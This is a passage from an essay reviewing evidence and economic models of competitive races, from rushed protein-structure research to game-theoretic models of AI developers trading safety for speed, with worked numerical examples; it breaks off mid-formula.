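*P* is the project's potential, the acclaim a perfect result would bring. *Q* is the quality of the work, which rises with time. *C* is the share of the credit the scientist can expect, which falls with time because a rival becomes more likely to finish first. The remaining term is the usual discount for delay.

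Suppose a scientist could reach 80 percent of the best possible quality in six months or 90 percent in a year. With no rival, she takes the year, if we ignore the discount for delay. Now suppose a rival is working on the same protein, and the scientist has a 70 percent chance of being first if she takes six months but only 50 percent if she takes a year. If the runner-up gets 40 percent of the winner's credit, the quick version is worth 0.656 to her and the careful one 0.63, so she rushes. If the runner-up gets 80 percent, the quick version is worth 0.752 and the careful one 0.81, so the smaller prize gap is enough to make her take the year.

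A project's potential multiplies every payoff, so it would not change a scientist's choice if her rival's behaviour stayed the same. Gan's model of AI labs has a similar feature. Potential matters because scientists invest more in starting promising projects, so each can expect more competition on them. The theory therefore predicts that the most important projects will be the most rushed and the worst executed.

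To test this, Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where most journals have required scientists to deposit their structures since the late 1990s. They studied the first structure published for each of 20,434 proteins. They estimated each project's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite its structure in the first three years, using only facts a scientist could know beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction is rough, explaining about 18 percent of the variation in citations.

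They measured quality with three scores. The first is the resolution of the X-ray data, which is similar to the resolution of a photograph. The second measures how well the model fits about a tenth of the data that the scientist set aside while building it. The third counts implausible angles in the protein's backbone. The archive calculates or checks all three, so scientists can't inflate them.

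Hill and Stein then compared projects near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) with projects near the bottom (the 10th). These are the results for ordinary university and company labs:

| What they measured | How | High-potential projects compared with low-potential ones |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Whether a second team had already deposited the same structure when the first team's came out | 3.8 percentage points more likely, up from about 6 percent |
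| Completion time | Time from X-raying the crystal to depositing the structure | About two and a half months shorter, down from 1.8 years |
| Quality | The three scores combined | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.7 standard deviations moves an average structure to about the 24th percentile. The completion time is less reliable than the quality scores because it excludes the time spent growing the crystal, which is often long.

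### Haste or harder proteins

Hill and Stein checked whether the quality gap arises because important proteins are harder to solve. Accounting for the size of each structure, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the gap by only about a tenth. They also compared different projects by the same lead scientist, in case careless scientists prefer famous proteins. Most of the quality gap remained, but the difference in completion time became too uncertain to count as evidence.

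A more convincing test uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. Journals published only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than 80 percent of other teams', so these groups had less reason to care about being first. For low-potential proteins, both kinds of team produced work of similar quality. As potential rose, quality fell in both, but it fell by 0.4 standard deviations more in the ordinary labs, which also cut their completion times by over four months more. Hill and Stein treat 0.4 as a cautious estimate of the effect of competition, since the genomics groups may have raced a little too.

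The genomics groups finished about a year sooner on average, partly because they seldom wrote papers about their work. A short completion time therefore doesn't always mean that a team was careless.

The evidence from recorded races is weaker. Structures that ended up in a race were hardly any worse than the others. Hill and Stein argue that recorded races are a poor measure of how much competition the scientists expected, so they compared human proteins with proteins from other organisms. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and their structures received about two months less work and were 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. The comparison assumes that human proteins differ in quality only because of competition. Taken literally, it also implies that making a race certain would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is hard to believe, so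 the genomics comparison is a better guide to the size of the effect.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They described a hypothetical project to 309 structural biologists and randomly varied the description. Those told that the project would suit a top journal put the chance of a competitor at 72 percent on average, compared with 57 percent among those told it would suit a mid-ranking journal. In a second scenario, scientists who expected a competitor planned to spend 11 months on the project, compared with 17 months for those who thought they had none. Competition lowered a score for planned quality checks by only 3.4 percent, though the scientists cut back more on repeating key experiments and running extra ones.

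Another 8,000 or so researchers, most of them in other fields, gave broadly similar answers, though promising projects raised the fear of competition more in structural biology than elsewhere. The answers only show what people say they would do, and fewer than a tenth of the researchers Hill and Stein contacted completed the survey. But because of the random assignment, harder proteins can't explain the differences.

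Legal scholars have had a similar worry about inventions, according to a review of the study in the online law journal Jotwell. Giving the patent to whoever files first may encourage inventors to rush to file and spend less time refining their inventions.

### What rushing costs

Publishing early does little harm if others can easily build on the result. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who in 1960 published a survey of egg proteins from over 700 bird species. If he had rushed it out with half the species, someone could have added the rest later without repeating his work. Improving a protein structure, however, usually means growing a new crystal and starting again. If a careful team needs a year and a rushed team takes six months, a later team may still need a full year to reach the careful result, bringing the total to eighteen months instead of twelve.

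Thanks to later teams, the best available structures close about 75 percent of the gap in quality between the rushed originals and what the genomics groups would probably have produced. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and Hill and Stein put the total cost of repeated work since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The top figure probably overstates the cost of racing, because it counts every repeated structure, including those that improved nothing.

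In the meantime, a poor structure can delay other research. By one published standard, about 35 percent of the ordinary labs' structures had too low a resolution for drug design.

The difference in reward between winning and losing these races is fairly small. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams who lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. Their projects were also nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal, according to an article by iSchools, an association of university information schools. The same article reports that 877 structural biologists greatly overestimated both the chance of losing a race and the cost of doing so. Scientists may therefore rush partly because they believe the difference is much larger than it is.

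Data from structural biology are the closest evidence so far on the trade-off between speed and care, and they support the claim that competition can lead capable people to do worse work than they know how to do. The size of the effect won't carry over directly to AI. AI developers may see a far larger gap between the prizes for winning and losing, which would push them to cut more corners, but they would also suffer in a catastrophe they caused, whereas a biologist loses little from a poor structure. The largest difference is that other teams could fix most poor protein structures within a few years, while there may be no second attempt after an AI catastrophe.

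### Too many researchers on the same problem

In the early days of structural biology, a team that had grown crystals of a protein could usually expect other teams not to work on that protein, so it had time to build a good model. This custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, argue that the lack of ownership over unsolved problems also leads too many researchers to work on the most attractive ones. Patents don't help, because they grant rights only after a problem is solved. Unlike Loury, they assume a fixed number of researchers, so the total amount of research can't be excessive, and the waste comes from the problems that researchers neglect.

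Their simplest example has two researchers and two problems, worth *H* and *L*, where *H* is larger. One researcher solves a problem with probability *p*, and two working on it together succeed with probability *q*, which is less than twice *p*. Society does best with both on the more valuable problem only if

(*q* − *p*) × *H* ≥ *p* × *L*

Each researcher cares about her own half of the expected reward, so both choose it whenever

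½ × *q* × *H* ≥ *p* × *L*

The second condition is easier to meet. Suppose *p* is 50 percent and *q* is 75 percent, and the problems are worth 150 and 100. Each researcher expects 56.25 from joining the other on the better problem and 50 from working alone on the other problem, so they both choose the better one. Together they produce 112.5 on average, but they would have produced 125 if they had split up.

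With more researchers, the mistake can be much larger. Suppose one hot problem is worth 1,000, many others are worth 100 each, and each researcher has an independent 50 percent chance of solving whichever problem they choose. Researchers join the hot problem until one more would push each person's expected share of the reward below the 50 they could expect elsewhere, so nineteen work on it. Four would be best for society. The other fifteen add about 62 to the hot problem's expected value, but they would have added 750 by working on other problems. If the hot problem were worth 10,000, about 200 researchers would work on it, while the best number would rise only to seven.

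Timing makes things worse in the full model. When someone solves a problem, everyone else working on it has to spend resources moving to a new one, and the winner doesn't take that into account. Society also has less reason to hurry than the researchers do. A valuable problem left unsolved this year will still be valuable next year, but no researcher can count on having it to herself then. As a result, researchers solve the best problems too soon and switch too often. In the extreme case, all the research together is worth only as much as if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem that anyone solves.

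These results come from a model and rough calculations, and they have exceptions. A valuable but unusually hard problem may attract too few researchers. If researchers could switch freely between problems and never duplicated one another's work, putting everyone on the most valuable problem first could be best.

AGI has the features that cause crowding in the model, namely one very large prize and a supply of skilled researchers that can't grow quickly. A bigger prize could then be wasteful even if it drew no new money into research and only moved researchers between projects. The loss would depend on what they would otherwise have worked on. If many of them would have done safety research, a bigger prize could make AGI more dangerous even if no developer had decided to cut corners.

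## Models in which AI developers give up safety for speed

The biologists Hill and Stein studied could rush without much danger to themselves. In models of AI races, a developer can also get ahead by taking less care, but if its AI causes a disaster, the developer loses along with everyone else.

### Winning and winning safely

*Racing to the precipice*, which first appeared as a technical report in 2013, contains the best-known of these models. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ* (mu). Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI. The AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster.

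The size of *μ* determines how much a team can gain by being careless. If *μ* is 10, capabilities can differ by up to ten points, and dropping all precautions adds only one point to a team's score. If *μ* is 0.1, capabilities can differ by at most 0.1 points, so precautions almost entirely determine which team scores highest.

A team values building a safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival building a safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who builds a safe AI, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

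Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The paper compares this to the situation of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The teams all face the same choice, so they settle on the same safety level, and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*.

If one team now lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because it matters who built the AI only if the AI works. The expected gain is therefore

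*ε* × *s* × *e* / *μ*

The cost comes from the cases in which the team would have won anyway. These have probability 1/*n*, and in each of them a disaster is now more likely by *ε*, so the expected cost is

*ε* / *n*

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

If this is 1 or more, they take full precautions. With *μ* = 1 and enmity 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.

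At enmity 1, both teams end up worse off than if they had been careful. With full precautions, each would have a 50 percent chance of building a safe AI. But if one team alone cut its safety to 0.9, it would win 59.5 percent of the time and build a safe AI about 54 percent of the time, so each team has an incentive to cut. They stop cutting at 0.5, where each has only a 25 percent chance of building a safe AI.

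Adding teams raises the risk because each team has less to lose by cutting safety. A team with four rivals wins only 20 percent of the time, so cutting safety rarely ruins a win it would have had anyway. Yet a small cut still improves its chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer rivals.

### How the prize enters the model

Enmity may sound like a matter of hatred, but ordinary payoffs can produce it. If a team values winning at *W*, losing to a safe rival at *L* and disaster at *D*, then

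*e* = (*W* − *L*) / (*W* − *D*)

Enmity is the difference between the payoffs for winning and losing, divided by the difference between the payoffs for winning and disaster. Suppose disaster is worth 0, losing 50 and winning 100. Enmity is then 0.5, and two teams with *μ* = 1 take full precautions. If the winner's payoff rises to 1,000 and nothing else changes, enmity rises to 0.95 and the risk of disaster rises to 47 percent.

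If all three payoffs grow tenfold instead, enmity stays at 0.5 and the teams remain fully careful. Gan's model has the same property. Teams can remain careful here even when the total prize is vast, as long as the losers do well too. With a payoff of 1,000 for winning and 500 for losing, for example, the risk is again zero. A windfall clause (a binding promise to give away part of any enormous profits) would also lower enmity by reducing what the winner keeps.

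Raising the winner's payoff from 1,000 to a million adds much less risk than raising it from 100 to 1,000. Enmity can't exceed 1 unless a team prefers disaster to losing, so with two teams the risk stays below 50 percent. In this model, a prize gap several times larger than what a loser would keep already causes most of the harm that a larger gap could.

The payoffs also measure how much the team cares about each outcome, which may not be proportional to money. If a second trillion dollars would matter little to the team's leaders, doubling the winner's profits would raise enmity only slightly. Leaders who wanted to shape the future according to their own values might care more about the second trillion.

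### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Now suppose that every team knows everyone's capability. The strongest team is ahead of the second strongest by *Δ* (delta). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by going slightly below *s* − *Δ*, which would be its own chance of building a safe AI. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*). The leader can make competing unattractive by choosing the safety level at which these two payoffs are equal:

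*s* = *Δ* / *e*

At enmity 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2. If it chose 0.3, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.1. A 10 percent chance of success is better than none, so the second team would take it.

When *μ* = 1, the better of two teams leads by an average of a third of a point, and the best of five leads by a sixth. If enmity is also 1, the risk of disaster is therefore 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

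There is also a case in between, in which each team knows only its own capability. A team then chooses *s* = *c* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), or full safety if this exceeds 1, so weaker teams take more risk. The formulas in *Racing to the precipice* give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
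| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' strength. Such a team might be the strongest, so carelessness could spoil a win it would have had anyway. A team that knows it is behind has no such win to lose, so it is more willing to take risks, and the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead.

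Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the race. In the last row, where capability counts for more, a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak. The winner is then careless only if both teams are weak, which is rare. When teams know everyone's capability, the winner is careless whenever the two teams are close in capability, even if both are strong.

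Emery, Park and Trager (2022) point out in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that two of the model's assumptions are extreme: the slightest advantage in score guarantees victory, and only the winner can cause a disaster. They studied a race between two competitors in which a higher score only improves the odds of winning. The race's decisiveness is how much a higher score improves those odds, and it plays much the same role as *κ* in Gan's model. Less decisive races are usually safer, because cutting corners brings a smaller advantage.

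Learning each other's capabilities leads competitors to cut more corners if they are evenly matched and fewer if they are far apart. Emery and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In other races, the reduction in corner-cutting outweighs the increase. The warning about information may therefore not hold for real races, which probably depend on luck as well as on small differences in capability.

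Relaxing the other assumption, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, makes the race more dangerous. Much of the risk then comes from weaker developers, who tend to give up more safety for speed. Each developer also has less reason to take precautions when its safety depends partly on everyone else's.

### When careless developers earn more

In the models described so far, teams work out their best choice in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers copy whatever has earned others the most. In its evolutionary model, developers in a population compete in pairs. Safe developers pay for precautions and work at normal speed. Unsafe developers work *v* times as fast but face a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out their earnings.

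Suppose the final prize in a race is worth far more than the income along the way, and unsafe developers move *v* = 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If two safe developers share the prize and earn 100 each per year of the race, two unsafe developers would earn 150 each per year without a setback, because they finish sooner. Two developers would earn more on average by both being safe only if the risk of a setback were above 1 − 1/*v*, or about 33 percent.

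When an unsafe developer meets a safe one, the unsafe developer gets the whole prize, worth 300 a year, and the safe one gets nothing. Before any setbacks, a developer equally likely to meet either kind would earn an average of 50 by being safe and 225 by being unsafe. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), or 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers copy one another and become unsafe, even though they would all earn more if they were all safe.

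Han and colleagues conclude that when the risk of a setback is below 33 percent, rules against unsafe development would do harm by slowing a worthwhile innovation. But they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings. Their thresholds stay the same when competitors share the setback, but much smaller risks would be unacceptable if a catastrophe also harmed people outside the race.

The prize appears in neither threshold, but it determines whether developers care mainly about being first. In one of the paper's examples, the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 rounds, and products along the way bring in 4 per round. The prize is then worth 100 per round, so speed matters most. A prize of 100 would be worth only 1 per round, less than the ordinary income that a setback would destroy. Stretching the race to a million rounds has a similar effect, and developers then tend to behave safely,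 sometimes more safely than is best by the model's measure of welfare.

Who competes with whom also matters. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates the same race when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe behaviour was considerably less common than when every developer competed with every other.

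### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the choice companies face in dividing a limited budget between speed and safety. In the model, spending more on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while spending more on safety lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed, so AGI tends to come sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

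The model also has a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below this size, but above it they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a firm may as well try to win because a catastrophe would affect it whether or not it had taken part in the race.

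Suppose winning the race to build AGI is worth 100 to a firm, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. If AGI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, building it is worth 80 − 200 = −120 to a firm with no rivals, so that firm wouldn't build it. Now suppose four rivals will build AGI whatever the firm does. If the firm stays out, its expected payoff is −200. If it joins on equal terms, it has a one-in-five chance of winning, and its expected payoff is 80/5 − 200 = −184. All five firms would prefer that nobody built AGI, but each does better by joining if the others are going to build it.

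The firm would join even if its entry raised the race's risk from 20 percent to as much as 21.6 percent. With a prize of 200, it would accept up to 23.1 percent. Even with this larger prize, building AGI at the original risk would have a negative value for a firm with no rivals. In this example, a larger prize therefore makes the firm accept more danger to build AGI, even though it would prefer that AGI did not exist.

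This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita suggests in the same article that firms may sincerely support regulation, because a rule that applied to all of them would relieve the pressure to keep up.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but when there are few firms it can also make the race less dangerous, because they can spend more on safety. If a large prize attracted investment to two or three developers, the extra money could lower the risk by paying for more safety work. The prize would do more harm if it attracted new developers.

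### Whether two rivals are safer than ten

Most of these models favour fewer competitors, and in Gan's calibrated cases adding labs also raises the total risk. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, has a model that favours more. In it, every developer completes a version of the technology and then competes for the prize. A developer can make its version stronger by restricting it less. But if any version has fewer restrictions than some unknown threshold, it destroys everyone, so the most reckless developer determines the risk for everyone.

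A developer that is more careful than the most reckless one lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. It therefore loosens its restrictions to match, and all developers end up equally restrictive. How restrictive they are depends only on the developer that values winning most.

Let *π* be the value of winning instead of losing, measured against a loser's loss in a catastrophe. By Polborn's formula, the incentive for each of *N* developers to loosen its restrictions a little, compared with what a catastrophe would cost it, is proportional to

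(*N* − 1) × *π* / (*N* × (*N* + *π*))

If *π* is 0.1, this comes to 0.024 with two developers and 0.016 with five, so two are more reckless than five. With more competitors, a slight increase in strength is less likely to change who wins. But if *π* is 10, the figures are 0.42 and 0.53, so five are more reckless than two. Three are more reckless than two whenever *π* is above 1, which corresponds to an enmity above 0.5. Extra competitors therefore make developers less reckless when the prize is modest, but not when it is as enormous as people associate with AGI.

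Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience. Waiting makes sense only if a firm can still profit after a rival deploys first, so it is more plausible for ordinary AI products than for a winner-take-all race.

### Would developers risk their own survival?

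In *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that a company that neglects safety to get ahead may cause a disaster that ruins its own victory. He uses a simple model to argue that competing companies are therefore unlikely to reach an equilibrium with very little safety, and that all of them would have better alternatives.

The model in *Racing to the precipice* partly supports him. A team's gain from winning is proportional to its safety level, *s*, so the gain shrinks as the race becomes more dangerous. For example, if there are two teams, with *μ* = 1 and enmity 1, and neither takes precautions, disaster is certain. If only the first takes none, the second team's best reply is a safety level of one third, which gives it a 22 percent chance of winning and a 7 percent chance of building a safe AI. As long as capability affects who wins, it is never an equilibrium for every team to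 take no precautions.

Safety can still be very low if capability matters little. At *μ* = 0.1, the same two teams choose a safety level of 0.05, and the risk of disaster is 95 percent. Each team knows that its AI will probably fail, but a more careful team would almost never get to build one.

A forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, makes a similar case to Ord's by comparing the relative fall in the chance of a safe AI with the relative rise in the chance of winning. For a small change in the model above, a team benefits from cutting safety only if the relative fall divided by the relative rise is less than the enmity. Suppose the enmity is 0.5 and a team could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, a relative rise of 10 percent. It would accept a relative fall in safety of slightly under 5 percent, for instance from 90 to 86 percent, but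 not a fall to 80 percent.

The same comparison shows when a race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which, whatever the other does, each side does better by racing, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that a central belief of those who favour racing is that the AGI race is such a dilemma, and disputes this, arguing that racing is against the racer's own interest. But in a model of international competition from RAND, an American research institute, incentives continue to favour acceleration.

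Suppose a careless lab always beats a careful one, and two labs of the same kind have even chances. Winning is again worth 100, losing 50 and disaster 0. If both labs are careful, each expects 75. If one lab alone becomes careless, at a 10 percent risk of disaster, it expects 90, so it switches. At a 30 percent risk, it expects only 70 and prefers to stay careful, provided it trusts its rival to do the same. If the rival is already careless, a careful lab is sure to lose, so it does better by becoming careless too at any risk short of certain disaster.

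The dividing line is a risk of 25 percent, half the enmity. If the winner's payoff rises to 1,000, the line moves to 47.5 percent. At a risk of 30 percent, both labs would therefore start a race that neither would have started for the smaller prize. Ord's argument is strongest when losing is tolerable and carelessness is very dangerous, and a large prize gap weakens it.

In Polborn's model, one lab's caution can't protect it from another's recklessness. It is always an equilibrium for all developers to drop every restriction, because keeping restrictions when a rival has none only makes a developer weaker. Safer equilibria may also exist, and if the developers moved one after another, only the best equilibrium would remain. But when a small advantage is likely enough to decide the contest, the only equilibrium is the most reckless one, even if every developer values the prize far less than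 survival.

Developers can also misjudge the danger. Polborn recalls that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, would have stopped it if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project went on. Polborn regards such precision as fantasy, because the scientists may have used the wrong model. Designers of an early hydrogen bomb misunderstood one of its ingredients, and it exploded with two and a half times the force they had calculated. In the example with two labs, a lab that believed the risk was 10 percent when it was 30 percent would start a race against its own interest.

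Even if Ord is right that very low safety is unlikely, moderately low safety could still be dangerous. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and enmity 0.6, the safety level is 0.83, which leaves a 17 percent risk of disaster. The teams accept this risk because they consider only their own losses.

Ord's alternatives include drawing lots to decide who leaves the race and enforcing an agreement on part of the work, such as publishing safety research. At *μ* = 1 and enmity 1, a coin toss would double each of two teams' chances of building a safe AI, from 25 to 50 percent, because the remaining team could take full precautions. The team that lost the toss would then expect to gain nothing, so it would want to start racing again.

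At lower enmity, the loser might accept the result. With enmity and *μ* both at 0.5, an open race is worth 0.375 to each team, while a team that drops out gets 0.5 if its rival succeeds safely. But it could get 0.75 by continuing in secret, because a rival that believed itself alone would keep its full precautions and win only half the time. Whether such a bargain could last depends on what the teams can see of each other and how they can respond. Models in which teams decide only once leave this out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make this point about several earlier studies of AI races.

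## Models in which rivals can watch each other and stop

A developer that can see what its rival is doing can hold back for as long as the rival does. In some models, this restraint becomes more common as the danger to both developers grows. In others, greater danger makes no difference or even prolongs the race.

### When the danger cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan argues that the size of the danger makes no difference. Two developers can each deploy an AGI worth *V*, at a cost of *I*. The AGI works safely with probability *p*, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each developer *D*. If the first to deploy takes the whole prize, the two payoffs are

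leading: *p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *D* − *I*

following: −(1 − *p*) × *D*

The cost of catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Each developer prefers to lead whenever *p* × *V* is greater than *I*. But deploying has a positive expected value only if *p* × *V* also covers the expected cost of a catastrophe.

Suppose the AGI has an 80 percent chance of working safely, deploying it costs 10 and a catastrophe costs each developer 1,000. Each developer would rather lead than follow if the AGI is worth more than 12.5, but expects to gain from deploying it only if it is worth more than 262.5. At a value of 100, the leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, so both hurry to deploy an AGI that each would prefer nobody to deploy. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

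If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000 instead, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to about 2,500. Developers then lose, on average, from more of the deployments they would have made anyway, but none of them deploys sooner.

The result depends on Tan's assumption that if one developer waits, its rival will deploy with the same risk of catastrophe, so waiting protects nobody. Suppose there is some chance that the rival will also wait. If the AGI is worth 100, a developer would then deploy only if it put the chance of its rival deploying above 65 percent. With a catastrophe cost of 10,000, that threshold would rise to 96.5 percent. A worse catastrophe therefore makes developers more careful, unless the rival is certain to deploy. A larger prize makes them less careful. If the AGI were worth 200 and a catastrophe cost 1,000, a 25 percent chance of the rival deploying would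 be enough for a developer to deploy.

Tan makes a similar point about nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive if its enemy also holds back, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. He also discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. Cooperation can last in that model if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the AGI race has already begun, so each developer has to take its rival's acceleration as given. That is a claim about the developers' expectations, which the algebra can't test.

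Comparing leading with following today also leaves out what both developers could gain by waiting another year, because in Tan's model an AGI becomes safer the longer they spend on safety research.

If each developer trusts its own precautions more than its rival's, a greater danger can speed up deployment. Suppose a developer believes that its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of working safely and its rival's only 70 percent. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, getting there first lowers the developer's expected loss from 300 to 200. Both developers may reason this way, although at least one of them must be wrong. Each would then deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to it, so shrinking the prize would not stop the race.

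Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow developers down, unless it led to new rules or changed the payoffs. A disaster could also slow them down, by the calculation above, if it made each developer less certain that its rival would go ahead.

### When a firm stops if its rival does

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can respond to each other. Each advances its technology at a fixed speed until it decides to stop for good. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing the frontier, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Once both stop, the danger is over, as if the disaster lay at an unknown level of technology that neither firm had reached.

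Once its rival has stopped, a firm weighs the percentage increase in profit from further progress against the hazard rate. If another month of progress would permanently raise its profit by 2 percent, the firm continues at a 1 percent risk of losing everything but stops at a 3 percent risk. A greater danger therefore makes the firm stop earlier. As in Gan's model, multiplying all the payoffs by ten does not change the decision.

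The same comparison limits the race while both firms are still in it. Suppose two equally advanced firms reach the point where neither would go on if the other stopped. If one stops, the other sees this at once and stops too. Either firm can therefore end the race, and both are better off if it ends there. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as a result, no equilibrium goes past this point. The argument also works with more than two firms, because each one that stops knows that the others will see it and follow. The firms can stop without a contract as long as they know that their rivals are rational.

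How far the race goes before it reaches this limit depends on how much a lead is worth. Suppose a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by the value of its technology, which grows by about 10 percent with each year of progress. The hazard rate starts at 1.25 percent a year and doubles every year. If customers always split evenly between the firms, both stop after three years, when the hazard rate reaches 10 percent.

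Now suppose a one-year lead raises a firm's share from 50 to 55 percent. Another year of progress is then worth about 20 percent to a firm level with its rival, and half of that comes from business stealing. The race can now last up to four years, which raises the total chance of disaster from 12 to 24 percent.

A larger market can shorten the race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms choose how much to produce, and better technology lowers their costs. When demand is high, they already earn a wide margin on each sale, so a cut in costs raises their profit by a smaller percentage. With the hazard rate constant at 0.5, the example's formula implies that raising the demand parameter from 5 to 8 moves the latest stopping time from 0.59 to 0.12, and that at 9 the firms never start.

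### Slow news and distrust

A firm that stops without its rival noticing falls behind, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing. If the news travels slowly enough, neither firm may be willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh work out the limit for a case in which a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α* and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate *β*. With a constant hazard rate *λ* and a discount rate *r*, the longest average delay that rules out an endless race is

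(*λ* − *α* + *β*) / (*r* × *α*)

In the paper's example, *λ* is 1 a year, so a race would end in disaster after one year on average. With *α* at 0.5, *β* at 0.25 and a discount rate of 10 percent, the limit is 15 years. Stopping is worthwhile even if the rival will probably notice too late, because a permanently safe market is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. If *α* were 0.9, the limit would fall to about four years.

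Beyond the limit, racing until disaster is one possible equilibrium, but so is both firms stopping. With faster news, the firms always stop eventually, but each would like the other to stop first, because whoever stops second gains a small lead. The firms may therefore go somewhat too far while each waits for the other. Faster news reduces this lead and shortens the wait.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may never stop, and news takes two years on average to arrive. With the numbers above, if each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9 percent, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may both stop or both race. Above 17 percent, an endless race between two willing firms becomes steadily less likely as that chance rises. At 50 percent, two willing firms fail to stop at most 4 percent of the time.

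These thresholds are low because the danger in the example is extreme, and the greater the danger firms share, the less they need to trust each other to stop. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the firms would race until disaster unless each believed there was at least a 38 percent chance that its rival was willing to stop.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help firms that distrust each other. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 and each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, both may stop immediately, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped is too dangerous. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, waiting is the better choice, so both firms wait and neither stops. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first is worthwhile because a willing rival will soon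 follow.

All of this assumes that stopping ends the danger. If the technology stays dangerous after development stops, a firm compares its percentage gain in profit with

(increase in the hazard rate) / (*r* + current hazard rate)

Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent and another year of progress would permanently raise the hazard rate by half a percentage point. If the hazard rate is 1 percent, a firm needs a profit gain of more than 8.3 percent to continue, so one that would gain 5 percent stops. If the hazard rate is 10 percent, the threshold falls to 3.3 percent and the same firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as having "nothing left to lose", since a large existing danger already makes the firm's future worth less, and it loses less from a little more danger.

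### Keeping pace with safety research

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh allow firms to slow down, pause and restart. AI is safe at or below a certain threshold, and the danger now depends on how far the most advanced AI is above it. As safety researchers learn, the threshold rises steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. AI above the threshold stays dangerous even if its developer pauses.

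The firms can race at full speed or pace, meaning that they hold their AI at the threshold. The outcome depends on where the hazard rate of a race lies in relation to two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*)
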